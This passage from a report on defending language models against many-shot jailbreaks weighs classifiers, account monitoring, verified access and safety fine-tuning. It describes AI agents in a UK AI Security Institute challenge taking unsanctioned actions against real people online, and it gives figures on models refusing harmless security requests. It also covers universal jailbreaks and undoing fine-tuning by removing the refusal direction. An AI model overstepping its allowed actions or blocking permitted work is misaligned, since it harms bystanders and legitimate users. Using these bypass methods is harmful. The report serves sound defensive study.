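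Even so, every combination in the table was safer than no defence. Examples of good behaviour can make a working defence worse, so a developer should test the system prompt and examples together, on the model that will use them. The six jailbreaks in the study used role-play, rewording and similar methods rather than harmful demonstrations, so the results may not carry over to in-context attacks.

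### Checks outside the model

A *classifier* outside the model can block a harmful request or answer even when the model would comply. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer before it reaches the user. If an output classifier receives only the answer, the demonstrations can't bias it toward treating harmful answers as normal, but it also can't take into account whether the user had a legitimate reason to ask.

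Combining a classifier with safety training can be very effective if the two fail on different requests. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 10% of harmful answers. If these failures are independent, only 0.5% of harmful requests get through. If the classifier tends to miss exactly the harmful answers that the model produces, up to 5% could get through.

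When attacks are rare, most of a classifier's alarms can be false even if its error rate is low. If 100 of a million requests for security code came from attackers, a classifier that caught 95% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else would flag 95 attacks and 9,999 legitimate requests. Fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be real. These numbers are invented, but the same problem affects any classifier if most of its users are honest.

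*Account monitoring* looks for patterns across many requests from the same user. It suits attacks that involve repeated attempts, such as an automated search for a working prompt. An in-context attack can fit into a single request, which leaves less of a pattern to find, although an attacker who reuses the same demonstrations repeats the same text across requests. Monitoring often acts only after the model has answered, so it can limit how long an attacker keeps access but can't take back code the attacker already has.

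Verified access addresses a different problem, which is that a classifier can't tell an authorised tester's exploit from an intruder's by reading the code. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme uses information about the person instead. Verified professionals presumably request more exploits than other users but make fewer malicious requests, so a strict classifier would produce even more false alarms among them. Loosening it for this group makes sense if the company can respond when someone steals or misuses a verified account.

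OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in that family, including the flagship, Sol, as having High capability in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI says it adapted the safeguards to what each model can do. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* gives the same classification to new versions of Sol and the smaller Luna, with the same set of safeguards. A High rating is a reason to have strong safeguards, but it doesn't measure how well they work.

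Outside testers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it is capable of (OpenAI, 2026). An attack that succeeds under those conditions may fail against the public version.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute shows why the configuration matters. In August 2026, the institute reported that it had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with AI agents based on several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 involving GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. It says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

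The incident shows that an agent can cause harm without a jailbreak or a malicious user, so a safeguard that checks only for harmful requests would miss part of the risk. The incident wasn't a test of safeguards, though, and the two actions involving Sol don't show what its classifiers would have prevented. Finding that out would require comparable runs with the classifiers on.

*Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit* (Callahan, 2026), an article on a small news site, reports that the Institute tested GPT-5.6's safeguards and found universal jailbreaks that enabled autonomous exploit development. If this is accurate, safeguards around a leading model still had serious gaps in mid-2026, though not necessarily because of demonstrations. The report is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the Institute's own account of its incident.

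### Costs for legitimate users

A defence against in-context attacks could also damage a model's ordinary learning from examples, since Anil and colleagues found that both follow the same kind of power law.

Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether fine-tuning had weakened in-context learning in general, using a puzzle that the model could solve only by learning from examples. Each example turned a row of ones and zeros into the words "odds" and "evens", with no explanation. The fine-tuned model did as well as the original. This is good evidence that training can suppress a harmful pattern without a general loss of in-context learning, but the test was similar to other number puzzles in the training data. A more demanding test would use examples that look dangerous but are legitimate, such as several proofs of concept whose format a security team wants the model to follow.

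The fine-tuning had a smaller drawback in ordinary conversation. When two judge models compared answers at the end of long, harmless dialogues, they chose the original model's answer in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%. The judges rated the answers as equally appropriate when they saw them separately, so the difference seems to be mostly in style. Ackerman and Panickssery expect that training on more varied conversations would reduce this difference.

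Unnecessary refusals are a more serious drawback, and they vary greatly between defences. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Llama 3.1 8B refused 9.0% with no defence and 9.2% with SafeEnd. A training method called MUSE raised the figure to 28.0%. But SafeEnd's effect depends on the model and the test. On another test, it doubled Qwen2.5 7B's refusals of harmless requests from 1.6% to 3.2%, which is still low.

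The contrast is even greater for code models. In Liu and colleagues' experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model, the original model answered 90.1% of a set of harmless security requests that could sound malicious. It answered 97.9% after the full PurpCode training, but only 26.3% after an earlier method called SafeCoder. SafeCoder made the model's code more secure, so somebody who tested only security would have missed the drop. PurpCode's result is good evidence that safety training doesn't have to make a model refuse more legitimate requests.

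None of these tests fully covers an authorised penetration tester, who needs working offensive code rather than a harmless script with an alarming name. Campbell and colleagues found that models refused defenders more often when the defenders said they had permission. A model with extra training against harmful examples might be even more likely to refuse a tester who supplied previous exploits along with such a claim. To measure how much this training hinders authorised testers, researchers would need to try real tasks from them, with and without examples, and count vague or incomplete code as well as outright refusals.

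Developers have fewer ways to defend *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download. A user who runs such a model on their own computer can leave out the classifiers, the account checks and any protective text in the prompt. Training is the only one of these defences that comes with the download, because it changes the weights. It still protects against a stranger's prompt when an honest company runs the model, which is why Ackerman and Panickssery recommend fine-tuning for these models. But they also note that anyone with the weights can undo safety fine-tuning. An attacker can retrain the model or remove its refusal direction, and then does not need demonstrations of compliance.
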